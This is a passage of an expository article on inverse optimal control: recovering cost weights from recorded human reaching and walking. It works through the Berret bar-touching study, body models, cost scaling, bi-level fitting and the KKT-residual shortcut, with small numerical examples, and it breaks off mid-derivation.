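# Recovering cost weights from observed behaviour by inverse optimal control, and whether they describe the person or the task

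## What inverse optimal control tries to recover

Inverse optimal control (IOC) is a method for inferring, from a recorded movement, which costs the mover was keeping low and how much each one counted. It assumes that the movement was the best available, or close to it, by some measure, and searches for that measure. Control engineers posed the problem in the 1960s for automatic controllers. Researchers in motor control, robotics and machine learning now apply it to people reaching, walking and handling objects. The result is a short list of weights, one for each cost, and it is unsettled whether they describe the person or the task.

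Take two people who reach for the same cup, 30 centimetres away. Ana's hand arrives in half a second. Ben's takes 0.7 seconds and gathers speed gently. An observer who has filmed both would like to know what each of them is trading off. Suppose that each dislikes two things, the time the reach takes and its abruptness, and that the observer measures abruptness as the square of the hand's acceleration, summed over the reach. Hurrying reduces the first and raises the second. The smoothest possible reach over a distance $d$ in a time $T$, starting and ending at rest, has a summed squared acceleration of $12d^2/T^3$, so the total cost is

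$$w_{\text{time}}\,T + w_{\text{acc}}\,\frac{12d^2}{T^3},$$

with one weight for time and one for acceleration. This total is lowest at the duration for which

$$\frac{w_{\text{time}}}{w_{\text{acc}}} = \frac{36d^2}{T^4}.$$

We can solve this for $T$ to predict the reach from known weights, or put in a measured $T$ to get the ratio of the weights. That ratio is about 52 m²/s⁴ for Ana and about 13.5 m²/s⁴ for Ben, so on this account time counts nearly four times as much relative to smoothness for Ana as for Ben. Real applications involve several joints, often seven or eight costs, and whole trajectories instead of a single duration. There is then usually no simple formula, but the inference is the same.

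### The forward problem and its inverse

Predicting a movement from a cost is an optimal control problem. It has a state $x$, which for an arm is the set of joint angles and their velocities, and a control $u$, such as the torques at the joints. The dynamics $f$ fix how the state changes under a given control. There are constraints, for instance that the hand starts on the table and comes to rest at the cup. Finally there is a cost, which attaches a number to every possible movement, and the solution is the control whose movement has the lowest number. In a lightly adapted version of the notation that Islam, Herrmann and Carrasco (2024), in *Solvability of the Inverse Optimal Control problem based on the minimum principle*, use:

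$$\min_{u}\int_{t_0}^{t_f}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\varphi_i\big(x(t),u(t)\big)\,dt \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot{x}(t)=f\big(x(t),u(t)\big),\quad x(t_0)=x_0.$$

Each $\varphi_i$ is a candidate cost, a term that may matter to the mover, and $w_i$ is its cost weight. A weight of zero drops the candidate from the sum. Researchers choose the candidates beforehand, usually from earlier theories of movement. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011) used eight. Three penalise unsmooth motion: jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) at the hand, jerk at the joints, and acceleration at the joints. Two penalise torque and changes in torque. The rest are mechanical work, the neural effort of driving the muscles, and a "geodesic" cost that favours short paths through the space of arm postures.

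IOC takes the movement as known and the weights as unknown. In words: find the weights whose optimal movement comes closest to the one that the person made. As a formula,

$$\hat{w}=\arg\min_{w\,\ge\,0}\; D\big(x^{*}(w),\,x^{\text{obs}}\big),$$

where $x^{*}(w)$ is the optimal movement under the weights $w$, $x^{\text{obs}}$ is the recorded one, and $D$ is some measure of the mismatch between them, such as the distance between two hand paths. Computing $x^{*}(w)$ means solving the whole forward problem, so the usual algorithm has one search nested inside another. Only the ratios of the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles the cost of every movement and leaves the best movement where it was. Berret and colleagues therefore set the weight on joint acceleration to one and searched for the other seven.

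A weight also differs from a cost contribution, which is the share of the total cost that a weighted term supplies on a given movement. For the most typical participant in Berret and colleagues' study, mechanical work supplied 58% of the total cost on average and joint acceleration 28%. The geodesic term supplied less than 1%, even though its weight was well above zero. Costs differ in units and size, so a large weight on a tiny quantity still adds very little. In the cup example, time always supplies three quarters of the total cost at the best duration and acceleration one quarter, whatever the weights are. Ana and Ben therefore have identical contributions, even though their weight ratios differ by a factor of almost four.

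### Why movement invites the method

The shoulder, elbow and wrist together allow seven independent rotations, but the position of a cup takes only three numbers to specify, so many arm postures can reach it. Even for a single final posture, the hand could follow many paths at many speeds. *Revisiting the Body-Schema Concept in the Context of Whole-Body Postural-Focal Dynamics* links this surplus, known as motor redundancy, to the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein's "degrees of freedom problem", in which the nervous system has to select one of infinitely many combinations of control variables that reach the same goal.

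People settle on much the same movement for a given task. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, use the example of reaching for a cup of coffee and call it surprising that behaviour is so stereotyped, both when one person repeats a task and when different people do it. In ordinary reaches across a table, the hand travels in a nearly straight line, and its speed rises and falls in a single bell-shaped curve.

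An experiment by Berret and colleagues found that most people's reaches stay regular even when the task doesn't specify an exact end point. Twenty people sat facing a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, closed their eyes and touched it with a fingertip in one quick movement. They did this 20 times from each of five starting postures. They could touch the bar at any height, but eighteen of them kept to preferred stretches of it, which depended on the starting posture. Of the other two, one touched points all over the bar throughout the session, and the other became erratic halfway through.

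Optimality could explain such regularity. If some of the available movements cost less than others, and people tend towards those with the lowest cost, then different people in the same situation will move alike. According to *Neuromuscular control*, a review from a biomechanist's perspective, this has been the predominant approach to the degrees of freedom problem for half a century. But the regularity shows only that something narrows the choice of movement, and a habit could do that as well as a cost could. It also doesn't identify a particular cost, since several quite different ones predict the same straight paths and bell-shaped speeds. The fit won't reliably show whether a person is minimising a cost either, because the search returns weights for anyone. It returned them even for the two erratic participants, with average errors of 6.1 and 6.2 centimetres. Most of the others had errors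 between 1.7 and 4.6 centimetres, but the largest error, 6.5 centimetres, was for a participant whose behaviour was consistent.

### From control laws to human walking

The inverse problem began as a question about machines. An engineer normally picks a cost and computes the control law, the rule that turns the current state into a control. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from the law and asked for all the costs under which it would be optimal. His analysis covered linear systems with a single control, fully measurable states and quadratic costs, which are built from squares and products of the variables. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because, as Obermayer and Muckler (1965) pointed out in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some cost if the choice of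 cost is free. Present-day IOC restricts the choice with a list of candidate costs.

Obermayer and Muckler, writing for NASA, were already applying Kalman's idea to people. They took published equations for human operators in tracking tasks, where a person watches an error on a display and works a control to cancel it, and computed the cost that each equation would minimise. For a first-order system with decay rate $a$ and feedback gain $K$, and with the weight on control effort set to one, the weight on squared error is $K(K+2a)$. In more complicated systems some weights came out negative, as if the operators had wanted certain errors to grow. Obermayer and Muckler suspected that the fault lay in the equations rather than the operators, because the equations might have left out variables to which people were responding. In the one example where they added such a variable, weighting it moderately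 removed the problem. They generally had one subject per condition and treated the work as exploratory.

In their report, they also raised the question that still divides the field. They wrote that the strategies people bring to a tracking task may in some cases be "highly individualistic traits", while in others many people may share a few techniques. Different strategies might serve one goal or several. They complained that experimenters gave such vague instructions that subjects were "doing various different tasks at their own whimsy", in which case two people's costs could differ because they were doing different tasks.

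Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately, through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Stuart Russell proposed in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They modelled behaviour as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. IRL infers the reward from the behaviour. Ng and Russell saw two uses for it, teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and finding out what a natural system is optimising. For problems with too many states to list, they approximated the reward by a weighted sum of known functions, whose weights are a counterpart of cost weights. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same form for the reward that an expert demonstrator is trying to maximise. IRL methods usually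 add a probability model of choice, in which better behaviour is more likely but not certain, and find the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, judge that IRL and IOC have in practice merged. They say the main remaining difference is that IRL uses a Markov decision process and IOC uses a continuous state-space model.

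Inverse optimal control came to whole-body human movement through robotics. In 2010 Katja Mombaur and colleagues fitted cost weights to the paths people take when they walk to a given place and finish facing a given direction, then used the resulting cost to plan walking for a humanoid robot. A year later, Berret and colleagues applied the same two-level method to arm movements.

### Four readings of a fitted weight

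Ana's ratio was 52 and Ben's 13.5. Perhaps the weight reflects a lasting preference, and Ana minds losing time this year and next, with cups and with door handles. Motor control research often assumes something close to this. *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* (Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) describes the assumption that rewards may change from task to task while the sense of effort stays constant, so a cost inferred in one setting should predict behaviour in another. However, a constant sense of effort might be the same in everyone, so the assumption could be true without any difference between Ana and Ben.

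Or perhaps Ben's cup was full. Ana would also have slowed down for a full cup, so the weight would reflect the task. People do shift their trade-offs in this way. Berret and colleagues cite evidence that when a pointing task demands more accuracy in the same time, people tense opposing muscles against each other and spend more energy. In IRL, attributing the weight to the task is almost the default. Adams and colleagues repeat the common view that the reward function is the most succinct description of a task. A machine-learning researcher and a movement scientist could therefore fit the same number and interpret it differently, the first as a property of the task and the second as a property of the nervous system.

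Current practice leans towards the task as well. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one set of weights per task as the norm and expresses doubt that a single universal cost is realistic. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and allows the weights on seven candidate costs to change between phases of a single reach. A weight that changes during a reach is hard to describe as a lasting preference. But the model assumes that the weights change, and adding weights cannot worsen the fit to the data used to estimate them, so a closer fit to those data would be weak evidence for the assumption.

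Ben's arm may also be heavier, more tired or less steady than Ana's. If people dislike force rather than acceleration, and Ben's arm is 20% heavier than the observer's model assumes, the fitted weight on force will be 44% too high, because force is mass times acceleration and the cost squares it. Ben's preferences haven't changed. Almani and colleagues warn that inaccurate body models can bias conclusions about how people coordinate movement. Leaving muscle noise out of the model has a similar effect. Larger motor commands are noisier, so a person with an unsteady hand has good reason to move slowly, and the observer will mistake this caution for a preference for smoothness. It is harder to decide whether fatigue changes a person's preferences or only their body. Berret and colleagues cite work in which tired people struck a new balance between accuracy and economy in fast elbow movements.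 One could describe this as a new preference, or as the old preference applied to movements that now take more effort.

Last, the number may depend partly on the fitting procedure. If the observer measures abruptness by squared jerk, an equally reasonable choice, the same two reaches make Ana's ratio 7.5 times Ben's instead of 3.8 times. Even a correct list of candidate costs doesn't guarantee that the fit will recover the true weights. Islam and colleagues prove that for certain simple systems, whose state decays along a single exponential curve, one standard method fails to return them because the trajectory contains too little information about them.

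These readings are compatible, because all four influences can affect a single fitted weight. In the example with force, Ben's fitted weight is his real preference multiplied by the square of the ratio of his true mass to his assumed mass, and the data can't separate the two factors. This complicates the search for a trait, a difference between people that persists over time and across tasks. Ben's arm will still be heavy in the next task and the next year, so his fitted weight could pass every test of stability because of his arm's mass rather than his preference.

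## Choosing the task, the body model and the candidate costs

The observer assumed Ben's arm was lighter than it was, which distorted his fitted cost weight. Before fitting any weights, the observer has to choose a body model, the movement to record, the candidate costs, the facts to treat as given and a common scale for quantities in different units. Berret and colleagues made all of these choices in their bar-touching experiment, which recorded 2,000 reaches, and most of the choices affected the fitted weights.

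### A target that leaves something to choose

Most reaching experiments use a point as the target, which makes it hard to tell costs apart. For reaches across a table, minimising hand jerk, torque change or the scatter due to muscle noise gives much the same prediction, and ordinary human variability can hide the remaining differences. If the target is a bar, people can also choose where on it to end the reach, and different costs favour different endpoints.

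In a simplified example, an arm has two 35 cm segments and starts with the upper arm hanging straight down and the forearm pointing level at a bar. The bar is 59.5 cm in front of the shoulder, or 85% of the arm's length, as in Berret and colleagues' experiment. For a fixed duration, the lowest possible hand jerk rises with the square of the distance the hand travels, so someone who minimises it will go straight across and touch the bar 35 cm below shoulder height. The lowest possible joint acceleration rises with the sum of the squared joint rotations, so someone who minimises that will touch the bar about 14 cm below the shoulder, 21 cm higher. If the bar is replaced with a dot at the higher spot, both people have to end there, and their paths differ by only about 3 cm at the widest. The participants' end points on the bar had a standard deviation of about 4.5 cm, enough to hide a 3 cm difference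 but not a 21 cm one.

Berret and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in simulation, with hand jerk and torque change, and found the two costs much easier to distinguish when the targets were bars than when they were points. To avoid suggesting an end point in their experiment, they used a bar so tall that participants couldn't see its ends without moving the head or trunk, and did not tell them where or how to touch it. They fitted one set of weights per person across all five starting postures, so weights that suited only one posture would fit badly overall.

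Letting participants choose the end point can bias the fitted weights, because their choice can depend on things other than the cost of moving. Participants looked at the bar before closing their eyes, and Berret and colleagues suspect that vision partly guided where they touched it. If someone simply likes to aim at eye level, the fitted weights on energy and smoothness will reflect that habit.

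### How much body to model

Two light sticks held each participant's wrist still, and the arm moved almost entirely in one vertical plane. Berret and colleagues could therefore treat it as two rigid segments with a shoulder and an elbow. Its equation of motion is

$$\tau = M(\theta)\,\ddot\theta + C(\theta,\dot\theta)\,\dot\theta + G(\theta) + F\dot\theta,$$

where $\theta$ holds the two joint angles and $\tau$ the two joint torques. The matrix $M$ describes how hard the arm is to accelerate in a given posture. $C$ covers the forces that one moving segment exerts on the other, $G$ is gravity and $F$ is friction-like resistance at the joints. Since muscles can't switch torque on instantly, the model lets the nervous system command only the second derivative of torque, which keeps the torques smooth.

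Errors in such a model don't affect all costs equally. Hand jerk can be computed from the recorded path of the hand without knowing any masses. Torque and mechanical work depend on the masses and their distribution along the arm, so a wrong body model mainly distorts those costs. The model also leaves out opposing muscles. A person who stiffens the elbow by tensing the muscles on both sides produces the same net torque as a relaxed person, so the cost doesn't include the effort of stiffening.

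Berret and colleagues found that adding a simple muscle model changed their predictions little for most costs, though more for neural effort. Wochner, Driess and colleagues (2020), in *Optimality Principles in Human Point-to-Manifold Reaching Accounting for Muscle Dynamics*, simulated the bar task with six muscles, whose force depends on their length and speed. They started from one posture and compared the results with Berret and colleagues' recordings. A combination of costs again predicted the human movements best. This supports a mixture of costs more than any particular weights, because Wochner and colleagues set the weights in advance instead of fitting them. They also gave each simulated muscle one constant level of stimulation for the whole reach, which rules out many movements that the two-joint model allows.

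The body model also limits which costs can be candidates. Bečanović, Bonnet and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait*, studied how two men who had had strokes distributed force among about 35 muscles in each leg as they walked. One of the 15 candidate costs was muscle power, which depends on how fast each muscle changes length. A model of joint torques alone couldn't have included this cost, even if it mattered to the walkers.

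### The candidate costs

The table gives formulas for the eight candidate costs in the bar study. $x$ and $y$ are the hand's coordinates, $T$ is the duration of the reach, a dot marks a time derivative and a bracketed 3 marks a third derivative.

| Candidate cost | Formula | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| Hand jerk | $\int_0^T \big(x^{(3)}\big)^2+\big(y^{(3)}\big)^2\,dt$ | Abrupt changes in the hand's acceleration |
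| Joint jerk | $\int_0^T \big(\theta_1^{(3)}\big)^2+\big(\theta_2^{(3)}\big)^2\,dt$ | The same at the shoulder and elbow |
| Joint acceleration | $\int_0^T \ddot\theta_1^2+\ddot\theta_2^2\,dt$ | Rapid speeding up or braking of the joints |
| Torque | $\int_0^T \tau_1^2+\tau_2^2\,dt$ | Strong turning forces, including those that hold the arm up |
| Torque change | $\int_0^T \dot\tau_1^2+\dot\tau_2^2\,dt$ | Turning forces that rise or fall quickly |
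| Absolute work (energy) | $\int_0^T \lvert\dot\theta_1\tau_1\rvert+\lvert\dot\theta_2\tau_2\rvert\,dt$ | Mechanical energy put into or taken out of the arm |
| Geodesic | $\int_0^T \sqrt{\dot\theta^{\top}M(\theta)\,\dot\theta}\;dt$ | Long paths between postures, with heavy directions of motion counting as longer |
| Neural effort | $\int_0^T \mu_1^2+\mu_2^2\,dt$, with $\mu=\ddot\tau$ | Large motor commands |

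The work term uses absolute values because a reach that starts and ends at rest at the same height takes no net work, apart from friction. Braking removes the energy that speeding up put in, so without absolute values the term would be the same for a wild swing and a gentle one. Berret, Darlot and colleagues (2008), in *The Inactivation Principle*, had already proposed a cost for arm movements that included absolute work.

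Two studies can use the same name for different quantities. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later refitted the bar data using a geodesic term without the square root. Its energy term adds the power at the two joints before taking the absolute value, so braking at the elbow can cancel pushing at the shoulder. Its energy weight therefore isn't directly comparable with the one in the original study.

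Berret and colleagues left out theories that depend on random noise, those that need a detailed model of opposing muscles, and those that don't assume optimal control. Without noise in the model, an unsteady person's caution again looks like a preference for smoothness. They also chose not to add arbitrary polynomials, because nobody could have said what a weight on one meant. That seems right to me if the aim is to learn about people rather than to reproduce their paths.

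### What to treat as given

In the bar study, the modelled person has to start from the posture that the experimenter set and finish on the bar with zero velocity and zero acceleration, whatever that costs. The bar itself enters as the equation

$$l_1\cos\theta_1+l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2)=0.85\,(l_1+l_2),$$

where $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the lengths of the upper arm and forearm. It fixes how far forward the fingertip ends up and leaves its height free.

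Real participants missed the bar's horizontal position by 2.2 cm on average. A strict constraint would not allow such misses. Wochner and colleagues instead added the squared miss to the cost as a penalty and multiplied all the other terms by 0.01. Their simulated person could therefore reduce effort a little by being slightly inaccurate, but the researchers chose how to weight effort against accuracy.

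Berret and colleagues also used the recorded durations instead of predicting them. Average reaches lasted between 0.70 and 0.78 seconds, depending on the starting posture, and individuals differed by roughly a tenth of that. Because duration was an input, the fit can't show why one person was quicker than another. Ana and Ben, who differed in how much they minded losing time, would have got identical weights under this setup, since each made the smoothest possible reach for the duration they took. Measuring vigour as an individual trait requires leaving duration free and putting a cost on time.

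### Putting the costs on one scale

The weights put costs measured in different units, such as joules and squared accelerations, on a common scale so that they can be added. Their size therefore depends on the units. Suppose the fitted weight on energy is ten times the weight on squared joint acceleration, with angles in radians. Measuring the same angles in degrees makes the acceleration term about 3,283 times larger, so its weight has to shrink by the same factor to keep the predicted movement the same. The ratio of the weights becomes roughly 32,800 to 1, although nothing about the person has changed.

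Berret and colleagues simulated ordinary point-to-point reaches under one cost at a time to gauge the natural size of each cost, and derived a scaling factor for each. The factor is 1 for neural effort, 10 for joint jerk, 100 for hand jerk and torque change, 1,000 for joint acceleration, 10,000 for torque and for energy, and 100,000 for the geodesic. Using these factors as weights gives all eight costs a roughly similar influence. Berret and colleagues used them to set the step sizes of the search and as one of its starting points, which made the fit quicker and better.

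In the gait study, Bečanović and colleagues divided each cost by the largest value it took in the dataset and made the weights add up to one. They also took square roots of squared costs and cube roots of cubed ones, so that doubling every force doubles every cost. Taking a root doesn't change the optimum of a single cost, but it generally changes the optimum of a weighted sum, even with the same weights, so a weight can be interpreted only together with the exact form of its cost.

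Dividing by the maximum can also distort comparisons between people. Suppose Ana dislikes force and lost time as much as Ben does, but the largest force cost in her recordings is twice the largest in his. If the observer divides each person's force cost by that person's maximum and leaves the time cost unchanged, Ana's weight on force will be twice Ben's. Using the same divisor for everyone avoids this problem.

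### What the bar data returned

For the most typical participant, five of the eight weights were above zero. In decreasing order they belonged to energy, the geodesic, joint acceleration, hand jerk and joint jerk. Going by the weights, this person cared more about short geodesic paths than about joint acceleration. The contributions give the opposite picture. As a formula, the contribution of cost $i$ is

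$$\frac{w_i C_i}{\sum_j w_j C_j},$$

where $C_i$ is the value the cost takes on the optimal movement. By this measure, as the earlier figures for this person showed, joint acceleration mattered far more than the geodesic. The scaling factors explain the reversal. A geodesic value is so small a number that it needs about 100 times the weight of joint acceleration to count equally, and it had nowhere near that.

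Averaged across all 20 participants, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%. Joint smoothness combines joint acceleration and joint jerk, which are too alike to separate with confidence. Hand jerk, torque and the geodesic cost averaged around 8% each but varied erratically, and torque change and effort contributed almost nothing. The weight on energy was roughly ten times the weight on joint acceleration. With these weights, 3.5 joules of work adds as much to the total cost as turning one joint smoothly through 57 degrees in 0.7 seconds.

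Fifteen of the 20 people clearly fitted this description, and a few others had both terms in somewhat different proportions. The two erratic participants had no energy term. Berret and colleagues took this to mean that the method had detected that these two were not optimising the same thing as the others. I'm more cautious, because the fit used each person's average path. The average of widely scattered reaches may not resemble any of them, so the missing energy term could come from the averaging.

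Berret and colleagues fixed the weights at ten to one for everybody and compared this mixture with each single cost. Joint acceleration alone best predicted where people touched the bar, with an average error of about 5 cm, against 8 cm for the mixture, 11 cm for energy and as much as 23 cm for effort. But it predicted the shape of the path badly, with a strong downward bow from two of the starting postures, while energy alone predicted too pronounced an upward bow. The real paths bowed slightly upward or were nearly straight, and only the mixture reproduced the curvature well across all five postures. The ten-to-one ratio came from these same movements, so the comparison isn't an independent test, although Berret and colleagues also report accurate predictions for reaches to fixed points. The best-fitting mixture also depends on the candidate costs and the body model. In the later refit,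 with different candidates and time-varying weights, joint acceleration dominated.

With the weights held fixed, each cost's contribution still changed with the starting posture, because the postures call for different amounts of work and acceleration. Berret and colleagues suggest that the brain might instead keep the contributions steady and adjust the weights to suit each movement. Their data don't show whether it does, but if so, a person could have a stable way of balancing energy against smoothness even though every fitted weight varied with the task.

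Neither a cost's contribution nor its weight measures how well it explains behaviour. For the affected leg of one walker in the gait study, maximum muscle force was the best single predictor of the muscle forces, with an error of 236 newtons, but its weight in the mixture was only 0.01. Muscle power had a weight of 0.56, although on its own it was among the worst predictors, with an error of 303 newtons.

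### When no weighting will do

The search returns the best weights it finds even if the list of costs is wrong. A large remaining error can mean that the list is wrong or that the search missed better weights. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, propose a way to distinguish the two.

Every set of weights has an optimal movement. Running through all possible weights therefore produces a collection of movements, and these are the only ones the list can ever explain. Take a list with two simple costs, where one is lowest when the hand touches the bar at shoulder height and the other when it touches 10 cm higher. Any mixture will land somewhere between the two. A person who touches the bar 15 cm above the shoulder is at least 5 cm out of reach for this list, whatever the weights. In general, the quantity of interest is the distance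 from the recorded movement to the nearest movement in the collection,

$$d^*=\min_{w}\,\big\lVert x^{\text{obs}}-x^{*}(w)\big\rVert .$$

Computing the distance exactly is usually too hard, so the method finds upper and lower bounds on it. Any weights that a search finds give an upper bound, because the movement they produce is in the collection and the nearest one can't be farther away. For the lower bound, Bečanović and colleagues relax the problem by replacing the products of unknowns that make it difficult with new variables, which have to obey only some of the original restrictions. The relaxed problem still allows every solution the original allowed, so its minimum can't be larger than the true distance, and standard software can find that minimum reliably. If the lower bound exceeds the error the observer will accept, no weights on these costs will fit the movement closely enough,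 and the list needs different costs. If the upper bound is within that error, the list can reproduce the movement. If the acceptable error falls between the bounds, the test is inconclusive.

They tried this on small artificial problems. In one, they made 100 noisy copies of a two-dimensional point that no weighting of a list of five quadratic costs could reach. The true distance to the collection averaged 4.09. The relaxation gave a lower bound of 3.78, and a nested search over the weights gave 4.09. A popular shortcut, which finds the weights that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions (the equations that an optimum must satisfy), gave 6.98. Its weights produced movements 70% farther from the data than necessary, so anyone relying on it would have judged the list worse than it was.

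The lower bound requires quadratic costs and linear constraints. A swinging arm meets neither condition, so the bar study has only upper bounds, which are the errors left after the search. Some of those errors are systematic. In every condition, participants spent longer slowing down than the mixture predicted, with acceleration taking up only about 42% of the reach. Random variability would not produce the same discrepancy every time, so the setup is probably missing something. It may be a cost for inaccuracy, which would make people brake early, but a wrong body model could produce a similar error.

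Noise can push a recording outside the collection even when the list is correct, so a sensible tolerance is about as large as the person's own variation from trial to trial. A small distance is weaker evidence for the list than a large distance is against it, because a list with enough costs will reproduce almost anything.

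## Fitting the weights with two nested searches

After choosing the task, the body model and the candidate costs, the observer can search for the weights. The standard method is bi-level fitting, in which a computer solves the forward problem for one set of weights, compares the result with the recording, adjusts the weights and starts again.

### The two levels

For $M$ recorded movements, the problem is

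$$\hat w=\arg\min_{w}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M} D\big(x_m^{*}(w),\,x_m^{\text{obs}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\ge 0,\;\;\sum_i w_i=1,$$

$$\text{where}\quad x_m^{*}(w)=\arg\min_{x\in X_m}\;\sum_i w_i\,C_i(x).$$

The lower line is the inner level. It holds the weights fixed and finds the best movement among $X_m$, the movements that the body and the task allow. $C_i(x)$ is the total of candidate cost $i$ over the whole movement. The upper line is the outer level, which changes the weights to reduce the distance $D$ to the recordings. In practice a fit goes through these steps:

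1. Put the costs on comparable scales and fix the overall size of the weights.
2. Choose starting weights.
3. Solve the forward problem for each recorded movement, with the same starting posture and target as in the recording.
4. Measure the distance from each predicted movement to the recorded one and add up the distances.
5. Adjust the weights and go back to step 3, until no adjustment brings a noticeable improvement.
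6. Repeat the search from other starting weights and keep the best result.
7. Test the weights on movements that played no part in the fit.

Step 1 has to fix the overall size of the weights because only their ratios affect the movement. Otherwise, the outer search could drift forever among weights that all predict the same movement. Berret and colleagues fixed one weight at one, but this fails if the person doesn't care about that cost, because the other weights then have to grow without limit to make it negligible. In that case, Berret and colleagues set that weight to zero and fixed a different one at one.

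For step 7, Bečanović and colleagues fitted weights to one leg of one man in their gait study and tested them on the corresponding leg of the other man.

### A fit small enough to do by hand

Suppose that a position starts at 1 and that being away from 0 is costly. There are two steps, and each adds a control $u$ to the position, so $x_1=1+u_1$ and $x_2=x_1+u_2$. The cost is

$$q\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)+r\,(u_1^2+u_2^2),$$

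where $q$ is the weight on squared position and $r$ the weight on squared control. For the inner level, set the derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ to zero:

$$q\,x_1+r\,(u_1-u_2)=0,\qquad q\,x_2+r\,u_2=0.$$

Writing $\rho$ for the ratio $q/r$ and solving for the positions gives

$$x_1=\frac{1+\rho}{\rho^2+3\rho+1},\qquad x_2=\frac{1}{\rho^2+3\rho+1}.$$

With a ratio of 1, the best positions are 0.40 and 0.20. With a ratio of 2, distance from zero counts for more, so the position falls faster, to 0.273 and then 0.091.

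Suppose the recorded positions are 0.30 and 0.11 and the ratio is unknown. The outer level tries several ratios and, for each one, measures the straight-line distance between the predicted and recorded pairs of positions.

| Ratio $q/r$ | Predicted $x_1$ | Predicted $x_2$ | Distance from 0.30 and 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.091 | 0.033 |
| 1.5 | 0.323 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
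| 1.74 | 0.296 | 0.108 | 0.004 |
| 1.7 | 0.300 | 0.111 | 0.001 |

A ratio of 1.74 is a sensible one to try next because a parabola through the squared distances at 1, 1.5 and 2 has its lowest point there. If the search continues, it settles at 1.71, but the recording is only precise enough to show that the person's ratio is near 1.7. Matching a first position of 0.295 would take a ratio of 1.75, while matching 0.305 would take 1.66, and both positions round to about 0.30.

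### Outer solvers, starting points and local minima

This example has a formula for the best movement and only one unknown ratio. The bar study had seven unknown weights and no formula, and computing the distance for one set of weights could take a few minutes. The computed movements were also slightly inaccurate. If a solver changes a weight by a tiny amount to see whether the distance rises or falls, these errors can be larger than the real change in distance.

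For these reasons the outer level usually relies on derivative-free solvers, which compare distances at well-separated weights without needing a slope. Berret and colleagues used CONDOR, which fits a curved surface to the distances already computed and tries the lowest point of that surface within a limited region, much like the parabola above but in seven dimensions. They found it more efficient than genetic algorithms, which combine the best trial weights to make new ones, and than searches over a fixed pattern of points. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, used the simpler Nelder–Mead method, which keeps a small cluster of trial weights and repeatedly replaces the worst of them.

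None of these solvers can guarantee finding the best weights. Bečanović and colleagues, in their work on testing lists of costs, point out that the outer problem can have several local minima even when every candidate cost is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest region). If we picture the optimal movements as points along a bent wire, a recording inside the bend may be close to both arms. A search that starts on one arm can then stop there even though the other arm is closer.

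Trying several starting points reduces the risk. Berret and colleagues started from random weights and from weights that gave all eight costs similar influence. Every search converged within a few hundred iterations, and they describe the resulting weights as quite stable. Fitting all 20 participants took roughly 10,000 forward problems. They also checked the inner level by solving some forward problems with a second numerical method. This check matters because the outer search would change the weights to compensate for any error in the predicted movement.

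### What counts as close

If some set of weights reproduces the recording exactly, any sensible distance leads to it. The choice of distance matters when no weights do. In the two-step example, the first step of an optimal movement is always $\rho+2$ times as large as the second. A person who hesitates and then hurries might have recorded positions of 0.60 and 0.10. The first step is then 0.40 and the second is 0.50, so no ratio of weights can reproduce these steps.

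With the straight-line distance, the best ratio is 0.81, which predicts positions of 0.44 and 0.24. Fitting only the first position gives a ratio of 0.39 and fitting only the final position gives 1.85, an almost fivefold difference from the same recording.

Berret and colleagues call the choice of a good distance an open question, and they tried two. One combined the distance between the predicted and recorded hand paths with the difference in their curvature. The other came from a statistical model of each person's repeated reaches and penalised a mismatch only in features that the person reproduced consistently. Their conclusions were the same with both. That is reassuring for the bar study, but the choice may matter more in other tasks, where the candidate costs may fit worse.

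### Minimising the violation of the optimality conditions

A bi-level fit is slow because it has to solve so many forward problems. A popular shortcut solves none. It uses the KKT conditions, which in the two-step example are the two equations from the inner level. In general they include the requirement

$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla C_i(x)+\sum_j\lambda_j\,\nabla h_j(x)=0,$$

where the functions $h_j$ express the constraints and each multiplier $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly a constraint holds the movement away from what the costs alone would favour. A bi-level fit takes the weights as given and solves for the movement. The shortcut puts the recorded movement in place of $x$ and solves for the weights and multipliers. If the recording is not exactly optimal, the left-hand side can't be zero, and the method looks for the weights that make it as small as possible. What remains is the KKT residual.

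With recorded positions of 0.30 and 0.11, the steps are −0.70 and −0.19, and the two conditions become

$$0.30\,q-0.51\,r=0,\qquad 0.11\,q-0.19\,r=0.$$

One requires a ratio of 1.700 and the other requires 1.727. The least-squares solution is 1.703, which is close to the bi-level answer and takes a single line of arithmetic.

This simplicity carries over to large problems because the weights and multipliers enter the equations only linearly. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) explains that the problem is also convex when the constraints are known and only the weights are missing, so the search cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum.

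Johnson and colleagues compared residual minimisation with bi-level fitting on three simulated systems: a linear system, a simple steered vehicle and a bent elastic rod. Each bi-level fit took 95 to 448 seconds and solved 71 to 133 forward problems. Minimising the residual took 1 to 4 seconds and recovered the true weights almost perfectly, while the bi-level weights were still slightly off when the search stopped. But the simulated recordings were exactly optimal and free of noise, which is the easiest case for a method that relies on the optimality conditions.

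The person who hesitated is a harder case. With positions of 0.60 and 0.10, the conditions are

$$0.60\,q+0.10\,r=0,\qquad 0.10\,q-0.50\,r=0,$$

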